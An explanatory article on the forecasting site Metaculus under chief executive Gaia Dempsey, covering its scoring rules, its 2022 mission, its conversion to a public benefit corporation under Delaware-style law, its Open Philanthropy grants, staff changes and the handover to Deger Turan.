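# Metaculus under Gaia Dempsey and its conversion to a public benefit corporation

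## Metaculus, its new chief executive and its mission

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events by assigning probabilities to them. The company behind it, based in Santa Cruz, California, combines these forecasts into one figure for each question, publishes it, and scores every forecaster once the outcome is clear. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched the site in 2015. Gaia Dempsey ran the company from 2020 to April 2024. During that time, the company wrote a public-interest mission, received millions of dollars in philanthropic grants and became a public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter, its founding legal document, names public benefits that the directors must balance against the shareholders' financial interests.

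Aguirre had earlier co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of technologies such as AI. Laughlin is an astrophysicist whose predictions, according to Metaculus's help pages, range from the milliseconds of high-frequency trading to the long-term stability of the solar system. The founders took the site's name from the Mentaculus, a probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

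### From a question to a score

Any registered user can propose a question. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them until two readers would agree, both before and after the event, on what counts as a Yes. "When will the United States collapse?" does not meet this standard, but a question about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050 does. Some questions are yes-or-no, while others ask for a number or a date, which forecasters answer by spreading probability over a range of values.

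Only the company's administrators can resolve a question, that is, declare its outcome. They work from the written criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract, but they cannot always determine an outcome from the wording. One question asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. The administrators thought this had probably happened but found no evidence clear enough to confirm it. They resolved the question as Ambiguous, so nobody received a score.

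While a question is open, Metaculus calculates the community prediction by taking the median of each person's latest forecast, giving newer forecasts more weight. A few extreme forecasts therefore have very little effect, but a broad change of opinion moves the prediction quickly. In 2020, Metaculus asked whether any calendar month that year would see at least 200,000 reported COVID-19 deaths. The question drew 217 forecasters, the community prediction reached 99%, and the answer was Yes.

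In a betting market, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, with real or virtual money, and the trading price serves as the forecast. Traders with larger stakes can move the price further. On Metaculus, people state a probability, and each person counts once, though recent forecasts get more weight. Metaculus uses real money only for prizes, so people who forecast badly lose points and reputation rather than money.

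The scores rest on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Metaculus has used several versions. The easiest to follow is the Baseline score, which it introduced in late 2023 and which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines for a yes/no question as

100 × (log₂ p + 1),

where p is the probability given to the true outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0 whatever happens. Suppose a forecaster says 80%. If the answer is Yes, p is 0.8 and the score is +68. If the answer is No, p is only 0.2 and the score is −132. A person who sincerely believes in 80% can thus expect, on average, 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × (−132), or +28. Claiming 90% in the hope of a bigger win would bring +85 or −232, and the expected score would drop to +21. At 99% it would be −34. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper": a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting an honest belief.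 Metaculus also averages the score over the life of the question, which rewards people who are right early.

Tournaments, sets of related questions usually with prize money, used a different comparison for most of Dempsey's time. Under Metaculus's 2022 tournament rules, the score on a question was the natural logarithm of the ratio of the forecast to the community median. A forecaster at 80% when the median was 40% would score ln(0.8/0.4), about 0.69, on a Yes, and ln(0.2/0.6), about −1.10, on a No. A forecast equal to the median scored zero. Metaculus points, the site's main score until late 2023, rewarded people both for beating chance and for beating each other. In *Metaculus Introduces New Forecast Scores, New Leaderboard*, the company described the Baseline measure as the more intuitive one.

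### Dempsey's route to the job

Before joining Metaculus, Dempsey worked in augmented reality, which overlays digital images on a user's view of the physical world. According to The Org's profile *Gaia Dempsey*, she co-founded the augmented reality company DAQRI and later founded 7th Future, a consultancy on the ethical use of new technologies. An older biography, Foresight's *Gaia Dempsey*, adds that she opened DAQRI's first European office, in Dublin, and oversaw the launch of its Smart Helmet, a device for professional users. According to the podcast Global Guessing, the founding scientists drew her to Metaculus in 2019. She said on the podcast that human augmentation connected her earlier field with forecasting.

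When Aguirre announced Dempsey's appointment on Metaculus, he wrote that she had been part of the team for more than a year, first as an adviser and then as "prime mover on the pandemic project". He did not say what she had done on the project. *2020 Forecasting in Review* mentions a separate site for pandemic predictions with its own dashboard, tournaments on the outbreak and on vaccines, and a series of questions for El Paso County in Texas. Aguirre stayed on as president of the board and promised that the founders would remain "centrally involved".

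The announcement is undated but most likely dates from the summer of 2020. Dempsey arrived in 2019 and had served for over a year when it was published. Metaculus numbers its posts in sequence, and this one is number 5137, while number 3667 went up in February 2020. The Org lists June 2020 as the start of her current role, though such profiles are weak evidence for an exact month.

### The mission of 2022

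For almost two years after that, the company had no mission statement as broad as the one Dempsey introduced in the spring of 2022. That September, she wrote on Metaculus that the aim was "to build epistemic infrastructure" with which people everywhere could "model, understand, predict, and navigate" the world's most important and complex problems. "Epistemic infrastructure" is the company's phrase for shared tools that help people form accurate beliefs. The site's help pages describe its purpose more modestly, as a central place to generate and combine predictions. The new mission included helping people use forecasts, and success at that is much harder to measure than accuracy.

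Dempsey wrote in September that she had first shared the mission in May, probably in an essay titled "Forecasting, Science, and Epistemology", which Sempere (2022) listed in *Forecasting Newsletter* among that month's news from the platform. She also wrote that core values supported the mission and guided the choice of projects, but she did not list them in the September post or her year-end letter.

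She was more specific about means. The company would pursue the mission in three ways:

- It would provide forecasts as a public service, to the general public and to nonprofit and government partners, and keep a record of how accurate they proved.
- It would foster a worldwide community in which forecasters could learn and practise.
- It would support research on forecasting by opening its data to academics and working with them.

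The company had largely carried on all three activities before 2022. Dempsey called the change an expansion of scope in her letter, *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*. The activities' public-interest framing mattered more, because the three commitments added to the charter that September follow it closely.

Metaculus also chose biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as its four areas of focus. Dempsey said the company chose them by asking where it could contribute to the most important problems, but she did not describe how it had compared the candidates. The four areas received uneven attention in 2022. Her September post announced a dedicated AI team. Her year-end letter described several projects on disease outbreaks and on nuclear risk, but climate appeared mainly through carbon dioxide emissions, one topic in a long-range project with the data publisher Our World in Data.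 The website still covered much more than the four areas. Its last tournament of 2022 was about space, and its moderators now give priority to questions on science, technology, health, geopolitics, AI and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

### Dempsey's case for forecasting, and its weak point

Dempsey gave her fullest case for trusting a crowd of volunteers on such subjects in a 2022 interview with the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, published as *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament with Metaculus' Gaia Dempsey*. Starting from the scientific method, she argued that people trust a theory more when it correctly predicts the result of an experiment, and that forecasting applies the same test to public policy. Scoring forecasts also separates the quality of an analysis from the rank of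 the analyst. She described Metaculus as a network of citizen scientists in which credit goes to accuracy "rather than the person's position or title".

This part of her case is fairly strong. The company chooses its paid Pro Forecasters mainly by their scores, and it normally asks for at least 75 resolved questions, a year of forecasting and a habit of explaining their reasoning clearly. There is also some evidence that credentials are a poor substitute for a track record. *2020 Forecasting in Review* reports that Metaculus forecasters generally did better than specialists in infectious disease in a 2020 tournament. But a forecast about 2050 can't be scored until 2050, so on the longest-range subjects a reader has to assume that skill shown on short-range questions carries over.

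Her second argument was statistical. Metaculus, she told FAS, gathers "statistically independent forecasts", so that accurate signals reinforce each other while "errors cancel each other out". The word "independent" carries most of the weight here. Suppose that each of N forecasters makes an error of typical size σ, and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has the variance

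σ² × [1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)].

With ρ at zero, 30 forecasters cut the typical error to 18% of σ, and 300 cut it to 6%. With ρ at a modest 0.2, 30 forecasters cut it only to 48%, and 300 to 45%. Past a certain point, adding forecasters hardly helps because the remaining error is shared. The same logic applies to the community prediction, although it is a median, not a plain average. Metaculus itself says on its help pages that biases balance out provided that the whole group does not lean the same way.

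Forecasters on Metaculus are not independent in this sense. They read the same news and each other's comments, and Dempsey encouraged newcomers to join the discussion. They can also usually see the community prediction. The company hides it when a question first opens, so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor the later ones, but its general help page says only that this lasts "for a while". On many tournament questions it stays hidden longer. The current version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the community prediction beats most individuals, so a forecaster could get decent scores just by copying it.

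The older prize rules made copying slightly profitable. In tournaments that ended before March 2024, a forecaster's share of the prize pool depended on the exponential of their total score, multiplied by the fraction of the questions' lifetime that their forecasts covered. A pure copier scored about zero, and the exponential of zero is one, so the copier could still receive a share of the prize pool. To earn more than that, a forecaster had to know something the crowd did not, which gave better-informed forecasters a reason to depart from the median. Comments improve each forecast by spreading evidence, but they also make the remaining errors more similar.

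Small crowds are a further difficulty. *Bottlenecks to More Impactful Crowd Forecasting*, a critical essay by a participant in such projects, notes that questions in a well-funded Metaculus tournament on AI progress drew only 25 to 35 forecasters each, and that most questions in its longest-range round had few or no comments. With so few forecasters, even their independent errors are less likely to cancel out.

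Dempsey also told FAS that the aggregation algorithm gives more weight to people with accurate records and so controls for cognitive bias. That description fits the Metaculus Prediction, which the company calculated from a model of each user's past performance and kept hidden until a question closed. The community prediction weights forecasts by recency alone. The Metaculus Prediction was only slightly more accurate on questions that resolved in 2021, for which Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome; zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always said 50% would get 0.25. The company retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024.

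Those numbers support a weaker claim than Dempsey's. The community prediction was much better than guesswork and, on average, better than most of the people whose forecasts went into it. This does not show that the errors cancelled. Even with a low average score over hundreds of questions, the community prediction can still be wrong on a question where everybody relied on the same mistaken source.

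### Outline of the period

Deger Turan succeeded Dempsey as chief executive. He had until then been president of the AI Objectives Institute, according to FAS's profile *Vehbi Deger Turan*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Aguirre, Laughlin and Wainwright launch Metaculus |
| 2019 | Dempsey joins as an adviser |
| 2020, probably summer | Dempsey becomes chief executive |
| Spring 2022 | The company adopts its new mission and recruits over 30 Pro Forecasters |
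| Summer 2022 | Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, awards $5.5 million |
| 12 September 2022 | Dempsey announces the conversion to a PBC and the millionth prediction |
| End of 2022 | Dempsey reports that headcount has doubled over the year |
| Late 2023 | Baseline and Peer scores replace the old points |
| April 2024 | Turan succeeds Dempsey |

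## The conversion to a public benefit corporation

Dempsey announced the conversion on 12 September 2022 in a Metaculus post, which opened by noting that forecasters had made more than a million predictions on over 6,000 questions. She wrote that the company was "now officially a public benefit corporation" and attributed the change to its work with forecasters, nonprofits, foundations, public agencies and academic researchers. The new structure would "better reflect our values and actions in the world", and she called it a "formal acknowledgement" of the company's aim to serve the public good. On this account, the conversion recognised what Metaculus already did. Dempsey named no activity that the old charter had prevented or that the company would now give up.

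The charter gained three commitments:

- to foster the growth, learning and development of the communities that practise and study forecasting;
- to support people and organisations that serve the public good by informing their decisions;
- to increase public access to information about forecasts of public interest.

All three commitments are broad, and none contains a number or a date. Metaculus could meet the commitment to decision-makers without publishing anything, for example by giving a health department a confidential report that informs its decisions. The commitment on access applies to forecasts "of public interest", and the company judges which ones qualify.

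Dempsey added that the team would report on the commitments every year. Her post did not include the text of the charter, the name of the state that issued it or the result of any stockholder vote.

### What a PBC is not

A PBC is a business that can sell shares and pay dividends to its owners. It pays tax like other companies, and donors cannot deduct gifts to it as charitable contributions. A nonprofit has no stockholders and cannot distribute its profits. If it qualifies as a charity in the United States, it is exempt from most income tax, and its donors can usually deduct their gifts.

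The name is especially confusing in California, where Metaculus has its headquarters. Under state law, a "public benefit corporation" is a type of nonprofit, and the for-profit form is called a "benefit corporation". Metaculus is a for-profit company. In a hiring post, its new chief technology officer, who signed as Dan, offered recruits equity "under our new Public Benefit Corporation charter", and nonprofits have no equity to offer.

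PBC status is different from being a "Certified B Corp", a private certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies against its own social and environmental standards. A company becomes a PBC by filing a charter with a state, and no official first checks how much good the company does. Dempsey announced the legal change and did not mention certification.

### The state of incorporation

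American companies often incorporate in a state where they do little business, and that state's law then governs relations between their directors and stockholders. Many choose Delaware, but the public record does not establish whether Metaculus did.

Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* (2025) identify the organiser as "Metaculus, Inc.", apply California law and send disputes to courts in San Francisco. These clauses don't establish where the company is incorporated, because they cover disputes with users and a Delaware company with a Californian office could use the same ones. The name "Metaculus, Inc.", which also appears in Metaculus' *Privacy Policy* (2024), doesn't establish it either. No known securities filing, trademark record or entry in California's company register settles the question.

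Delaware is still the best guess for where Metaculus is incorporated. Delaware calls this kind of for-profit company a "public benefit corporation", and Dempsey's year-end letter referred to "three specific public benefits in our charter", which is close to the wording of the Delaware statute. But Colorado and a few other states also use the term, and other states' laws contain phrases similar to Dempsey's. The state matters because California requires its for-profit benefit corporations to publish a report every year and Delaware does not. Delaware's rules are the standard model for a company like Metaculus, but they may not be the ones it has to follow.

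If Metaculus is incorporated in Delaware, anyone could confirm the conversion by ordering its charter. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes doing this for the AI company Anthropic and receiving past versions as well as the current one. In 2020, Delaware charged $50 to certify a copy, plus $2 a page.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Delaware passed its first PBC law in 2013, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025). Practical Law (2020), a legal reference service, describes a PBC as similar to a traditional corporation but with more requirements. The most important one concerns the board. Directors of a traditional Delaware company must ultimately promote stockholder value, as a law firm's advisory, Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022), explains. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's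 *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors of a PBC must balance three interests:

- the stockholders' financial return;
- what is best for the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefits that the charter names.

At Metaculus, the people materially affected would plausibly include forecasters, employees and the agencies that rely on the forecasts. The statute does not weight or rank the goals that the board balances. Profit remains a legitimate aim, and *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) includes maximising it among those goals.

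A dispute over the classified-advertising site Craigslist shows what directors gain from public benefit status. Its founders, who wanted to keep most of the site free, adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would have diluted the stake of eBay, a minority stockholder, if eBay bought more shares. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck the plan down in 2010. *AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, uses the case to argue that the law will not let directors of an ordinary company put a mission ahead of stockholder returns. This is true of directors who openly renounce profit, as Craigslist's founders more or less did, but courts give ordinary boards wide latitude when they can connect a free service to the company's long-term value. Metaculus could have defended its free public forecasts this way before 2022, because they attract forecasters and advertise its paid work.

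The law also protects PBC directors when they balance competing interests. A court will accept their decision if they informed themselves, had no conflicting personal interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Few decisions fail that last test. Owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest, so a founder with a large stake could vote for the more profitable option.

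Stockholders are also unlikely to win money damages. Delaware allows a charter to excuse directors from paying damages for breaches of duty, except in cases such as disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a director without a conflict of interest is not disloyal or acting in bad faith merely because they fail to balance the three interests, unless the charter says otherwise. If the charter excuses directors from damages, a stockholder who won a case about balancing might get a court order, but not a payment from the directors.

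Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the outstanding shares, alone or together, on the day they sue can bring such a case. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, even if they amount to less than 2%. People outside the company cannot enforce the public benefit provisions, because under section 365 directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct.

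Even the labelling rules are for investors, and they don't require a PBC to tell the users of its website that it is one. A PBC must identify itself as such in the heading of its charter, on stock certificates and in every notice of a stockholders' meeting. It may leave the term out of its name, as "Metaculus, Inc." does, but a private company that does so must tell each person to whom it issues shares that it is a PBC.

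### Converting, and converting back

An existing company becomes a PBC by amending its charter. The board proposes the amendment, the stockholders vote on it, and the company files the new text with the state. Delaware used to require the approval of two-thirds of the stock. The General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2020), which the governor signed on 16 July that year, lowered the threshold to a majority.

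The Act also ended appraisal rights for stockholders who oppose a conversion, so they can no longer ask a court to set a fair value for their shares and make the company pay it. The Grunin Center attributes a rise in conversions to the 2020 changes, and Wilson Sonsini described a "dramatic shift in practice" eight months before Metaculus's announcement. If Metaculus is a Delaware company, it converted when doing so had become common and fairly easy.

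The same Act also made it easier to give up PBC status, by letting a majority vote turn a PBC back into an ordinary company. A charter can make the commitments harder to remove by requiring a larger vote, but Dempsey did not mention such a clause. Four years later, in autumn 2026, Metaculus still described itself as a "Public Benefit Corporation" in its website footer.

### A hypothetical sale of exclusive forecasts

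Suppose that Delaware law applies and that an investment fund offers Metaculus $2 million for two years' exclusive use of its forecasts on infectious disease. Without the deal, the company would publish them.

The offer differs from a service that Metaculus already sells. In 2022 the company developed private forecasting spaces, where an organisation can collect confidential forecasts, and in 2026 it still listed "Private Instances" among its services. The fund in the example would take something away from the public, unlike a firm that asks its own staff to forecast in such a space.

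The board would first have to consider the stockholders' interests as investors, and $2 million is attractive to them. It would also have to consider the forecasters, who may have volunteered because they expected the public to benefit, and the health departments that would lose a source of information. The charter's commitments conflict here. Exclusivity reduces public access to forecasts on a subject of public interest, but the fee could pay for training, research and free tournaments on other subjects, all of which would help the forecasting communities. The directors might argue that the money would increase public access overall.

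The directors could lawfully refuse, and the public benefits in the charter would make refusing easier to defend against a stockholder who wanted the money. They could probably also accept. Either decision would be hard to challenge if they first found out who uses the disease forecasts, estimated the harm from withdrawing them, considered alternatives such as a short delay before publication, and excluded any director with a stake in the fund.

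If the company had 10 million shares outstanding, a challenger would need 200,000 of them. An employee with 50,000 could not sue alone but could join others who together held another 150,000. A forecaster, reader or health department with no shares could not sue over the balance.

Forecasters' contract with the company would not help them much either. Under the 2025 rules of the Bridgewater tournament, entrants keep ownership of what they submit but give Metaculus a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use it, and the sponsor receives similar rights. These terms apply to one competition, so they do not show what earlier forecasters agreed to. The forecasters' real power would be to stop forecasting, which the board of even an ordinary company would have good reason to consider.

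### The promise of annual reports

Delaware requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, about the public benefits in its charter and the people it materially affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it, but its charter or bylaws can require publication, more frequent statements, or an outside standard or certificate.

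Dempsey promised yearly reports, which is more than the statute requires, but it is not clear that the charter contains this promise. She wrote that the charter now contained the commitments, and that they "will be reported on annually by our team". The most natural reading is that the commitments are in the charter and the reporting is a promise by management. A reporting clause in the charter would bind later managers until the stockholders removed it, but Dempsey's successor could choose not to keep a promise she made in a post.

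The nearest thing to a first report is Dempsey's letter about 2022. The copy on the company's own site, Gaia's *Metaculus Year in Review* (2023), which she posted under her first name, has the date 5 January 2023. It was a public letter to the forecasting community, and she did not present it as a benefit report. It covers the statute's four parts unevenly:

| What Delaware requires | What Dempsey's letter contains |
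|---|---|
| The board's objectives for the public benefits | The mission and three kinds of activity, with no objectives from the board |
| Standards for measuring progress | None |
| Facts based on those standards | 13 new tournaments with $77,500 in prizes, over 1,000 aggregate forecasts, 40 essays, and forecasts embedded in over 800 news articles |
| An assessment of success | General satisfaction with the year, with no verdict on each commitment |

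The figures are relevant to the charter. The embedded forecasts widened public access, and a data science hackathon, which Dempsey had promised in the September announcement, served the commitment to the forecasting communities. But the figures measure only activity. Stockholders cannot learn from a count of 800 articles how many people read or understood the forecasts, and without a target nobody can judge whether 800 was a good result. Dempsey mentioned the three public benefits only in passing, without listing them, and did not report falling short on any commitment.

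The year-end letter appeared less than four months after the conversion, so it would be unfair to fault it as a failed legal document. On the ordinary reading of Delaware's two-year rule, the first statement was not due until September 2024, about five months after Dempsey had left. Her own promise made a first report due by September 2023. No formal benefit report from Metaculus has surfaced for that year or any other. Stockholders may still have received statements, because Delaware lets a company keep them private. Forecasters who read the announcement had more reason to expect something public, and the letter is the only clear candidate from Dempsey's time.

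Some companies do publish such reports. System, which runs a database of statistical relationships, reviewed the nine commitments in its charter one at a time in its *2025 Public Benefit Report* (Orudiakumo, 2026). One commitment was to keep content shared by users free and open, and the company acknowledged that it did not currently support such content. Another concerned the use of profits. System did not have any yet, but expected to fulfil the commitment once it did. The report contains few measurements apart from figures on staff diversity, and several of its answers are a single sentence, but it addresses every commitment, including those that System had not yet met.

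## Grants, hiring and who made the decisions

One grant largely funded the growth that Dempsey described in her letter about 2022. Open Philanthropy awarded Metaculus $5.5 million in May of that year. The company's known grants before then totaled less than $1 million. By the month Dempsey stepped down, two more awards had brought Open Philanthropy's total to more than $11 million.

### The known grants

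Open Philanthropy's database lists five awards to Metaculus. The dates of the three largest come from the grant pages of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which gives much of its money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. *Metaculus — Platform Development* covers the $5.5 million award, and *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* and *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* cover the later two. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects connected with effective altruism, described its grants in the payout report *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021).

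| Date | Amount | Funder | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably July 2019 | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy | Forecasting the future of machine learning |
| 2021 | $308,043 | EA Infrastructure Fund | Salaries, tournaments, a question author and prizes |
| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Open Philanthropy | Improving the platform and the company's services |
| October 2022 (announced) | Not published | FTX Future Fund | Long-range forecasts with Our World in Data |
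| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Open Philanthropy | Improving the platform |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Open Philanthropy | Improving the platform |
| Undated | $532,400 | Open Philanthropy | Tournaments comparing language models with humans |

The first $100,000 was payment for contract work. Open Philanthropy rarely publishes pages about contracts but made an exception for this one, which Carl Shulman, an outside investigator, had recommended. The page has no date, so July 2019 is inferred from the page on the $5.5 million, which mentions support that month, and from the database, which lists no other early award.

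The 2021 figure combines grants of $234,543 and $73,500, made about two months apart. Daniel and colleagues expected the larger grant to support around ten tournaments and an annual survey of the company's impact. The smaller one paid for a question author for a year and put $20,000 into prizes. They also mentioned two earlier, smaller grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a sister fund, but gave no amounts, so the table omits them.

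When Metaculus launched the Our World in Data project, it confirmed a grant from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, but did not publish the amount. The $20,000 figure that has circulated for the grant is the prize pool given in the launch announcement. The grant may well have been larger, since the project also used paid Pro Forecasters. FTX went bankrupt about a month after the launch. When a reader asked whether the prizes were safe if creditors reclaimed the money, the company promised that winners would be paid but did not say whether it had received the grant.

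### Why a foundation paid a for-profit company

Open Philanthropy wanted to use the forecasts. It expected the 2022 grant to lead to better planning tools for itself, its grantees and "many others", especially on extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. A year later, it hoped for more accurate and better calibrated forecasts in the fields where it worked. (Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.) In 2024 it also cited the company's strong track record and its sale of forecasting services to organisations.

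One economic argument for such a grant, which the funder did not spell out, is that anyone can read Metaculus's published forecasts for free, so the company cannot recover much of their value from readers. A foundation can cover the cost without needing a return. American tax law allows a private foundation to fund a business for a charitable purpose if it monitors how the business spends the money.

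A grant that improves a company's platform also makes the company more valuable, which benefits its stockholders. The three public benefits in Metaculus's charter may have reassured a funder that the money would serve more than the owners, although the award came before the company committed to them. Dempsey publicised the grant on 28 July 2022 in *Metaculus Awarded $5.5M Grant to Advance Forecasting as a Public Good*, a post signed with her first name (Gaia, 2022). She later wrote that the company had committed itself to the public benefits "shortly after" securing the money. Neither she nor Open Philanthropy described the conversion as a condition of the grant, so any link between the two is a guess.

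### Reliance on one funder

Open Philanthropy supplied about 97% of the known grant money in the table. Its share of Metaculus's total income would be lower because the company also sold services, but Metaculus has not published its revenue.

The awards came roughly a year apart, and each was smaller than the one before. Assuming an average employee cost $150,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, a staff of 25 would cost $3.75 million a year, and the April 2023 grant would have covered less than ten months of payroll. Open Philanthropy did not state how long each grant was meant to last, so this estimate only roughly indicates how much the company needed the next one.

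Metaculus could not easily find a second large funder. In 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund adopted a tentative policy of not supporting organisations that already had Open Philanthropy grants and planned to seek more. Daniel and colleagues explained that a second grant could raise an organisation's funding above the level Open Philanthropy had deliberately chosen, and could duplicate the work of assessing it. They acknowledged that large organisations would ideally have several funders, and they allowed exceptions. If the policy remained in force, the $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy made Metaculus ineligible by default for more money from the fund, its other main known backer. The fund was also not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which had given it $500,000.

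Funders could influence the choice of questions much more easily than the answers. They could simply pay for one subject and not another, but to change a community prediction they disliked, they would have to persuade many forecasters, who would lose points if they were wrong. Funders openly influenced the choice of questions with the 2021 grants. The fund paid for tournaments on topics relevant to effective altruism, and the question author's likely tasks included helping to choose those topics. Open Philanthropy's large awards left Metaculus more room for choice. Dempsey called the 2022 grant "core funding", which normally supports an organisation as a whole, and the company worked on nuclear risk and climate as well as the two subjects the funder had named.

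The people involved also knew each other. Michael Aird, who assessed the 2021 applications for the EA Infrastructure Fund, was working with Metaculus on a tournament at the time. He disclosed this and did not vote, but he gathered the information and gave the other managers his views. Open Philanthropy, a funder, had also been a partner in earlier tournaments on AI progress and animal welfare. There is no public evidence that a funder changed a question's wording or resolution, or a published forecast.

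### New teams, and early departures

Metaculus began its expansion by recruiting managers. It advertised for a chief of staff, a chief technology officer, an AI forecasting lead and a director of forecasting programmes, as well as an analyst to manage projects for government partners. Dempsey reported that by the end of 2022 headcount had doubled and the company had new leadership, AI forecasting, engineering and design teams. Some of the engineers would not start until early 2023, so her count may have included people who had accepted jobs but not yet started.

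She did not say how many employees the company had. According to an unsourced count, it had 25 in 2023, which would mean it started 2022 with about a dozen. In 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund helped pay six of them, whose combined hours equaled 3.15 full-time jobs.

Dan Schwarz was Metaculus's chief technology officer. According to FutureSearch, the company he later co-founded, he had been a software engineer at Google and at Waymo, the self-driving car company, and had built Google's internal prediction market. The Lifeboat Foundation says the market had more than 15,000 users. In a hiring post signed "Dan", he opened engineering jobs at Metaculus to junior candidates for the first time and told them that the company was "well funded by Open Philanthropy".

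He also offered them equity. Shares or options would give employees a share of any future profits or sale proceeds, but their value is hard to guess in a company that gives away its main product and depends on grants. Metaculus has not published how much of the company it set aside for staff, or whether their shares carry voting rights.

In its September announcement, Metaculus (2022) said it had promoted Lawrence Phillips from senior machine learning engineer to AI forecasting lead. He began hiring two analysts and another engineer to organise the company's existing AI analyses, build quantitative models, run tournaments and brief decision-makers. Phillips was also due to publish a detailed roadmap "in the near future", but it is unclear whether he did. Dempsey's year-end letter mentioned a product roadmap for 2023 but no roadmap for AI forecasting.

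Schwarz and Phillips both soon left Metaculus, though the exact dates are not public. They founded FutureSearch in August 2023, less than a year after the September announcement. FutureSearch also hired two former Metaculus employees, research scientist Peter Mühlbacher and director of engineering Daniel Hnyk. Two of the four teams that Dempsey had presented as an achievement of 2022 therefore lost senior people early, and the AI team lost the person who had been planning its work.

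FutureSearch became a competitor of sorts to Metaculus, including for grants. Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch Benchmark for Language Model Forecasting* records a $606,600 grant for a public test of how well language models forecast geopolitical events, made through a request for proposals on testing AI agents. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* describes the $532,400 award to Metaculus as coming through a request on the same subject. FutureSearch was still in business in October 2026, when Hürriyet Daily News quoted Schwarz in *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

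### The board, the managers and the moderators

Metaculus has not published a full list of its directors, its stockholders or their voting rights, which is normal for a private company. Stockholders elect the board, and the board can replace the chief executive, so whoever holds most of the votes ultimately controls the company. The three founders may have held a majority, but no public document confirms it.

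Aguirre, then president of the board, announced Dempsey's appointment on Metaculus. He expected her to make the company move faster and in new directions, which suggests that she had real freedom as chief executive. It is less clear what the founders' continuing "central" involvement meant in practice. Dempsey usually wrote "we" when she described major decisions, including the conversion, without distinguishing the managers from the board. The conversion must have needed more than her approval, since changing a charter normally takes a vote of the board and the stockholders. She and her managers presumably handled hiring, partnerships and daily operations.

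The mission excludes very few projects, because Metaculus could claim that a tournament on almost any serious subject helps people understand an important and complex problem. The company also went outside its four focus areas. Its choice of projects probably depended in large part on available money and willing partners.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Dempsey's company recruited Pro Forecasters and introduced another check, a review for "infohazards", true information that could help someone do harm. For example, a published forecast of where an army was most likely to break through could help the attacker. Dempsey did not explain who carried out the review, what standard they applied or whether they had ever withheld a forecast. After September 2022, anyone withholding one would also have had to consider the charter's commitment to public access.

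Forecasters had little formal power. Metaculus required "community moderators" to approve their questions and essays, and unelected moderators and administrators settled disagreements over wording or resolution.

### The handover to Deger Turan

Turan became chief executive in April 2024, the same month as the $2.75 million award. Open Philanthropy had probably assessed the application while Dempsey was still in charge. Besides leading the AI Objectives Institute, Turan had founded Cerebra Technologies, which forecast shifts in public opinion and consumer demand. According to FAS, governments, hedge funds and retailers used its forecasts.

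Dempsey may have kept a role at Metaculus as a board member and special adviser. An undated online profile lists her in both positions but gives no sources, so the evidence is weak. If the profile is right, she could vote on the board that supervised her successor.

Turan kept AI as a priority but shifted the emphasis from forecasting AI's development, which Phillips's team was supposed to do, to measuring how well AI systems could forecast. In June 2024 Metaculus announced a series of tournaments for this purpose, with $120,000 in prizes. The following month christian, who posted the company's updates on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had donated credits for using their models, so Metaculus was accepting help from companies whose products it was testing. The contest continued after Turan's first year, and Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is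 Nearly Gone*, found the human professionals only narrowly ahead.

Turan's clearest break with the past was to publish the website's source code, a plan he announced on 5 June 2024, less than two months after taking over. In *Open Sourcing Metaculus* (2024), he argued that forecasters needed to be able to trust the platform and that outsiders would bring ideas and extra capacity. When he arrived, colleagues were already discussing the idea but worried about security, the state of the code and forecasters who might exploit flaws in the scoring. After the new scores had worked without problems for some time, he judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. He kept the option of selling proprietary products to businesses because he thought earning revenue would help make forecasting more useful.

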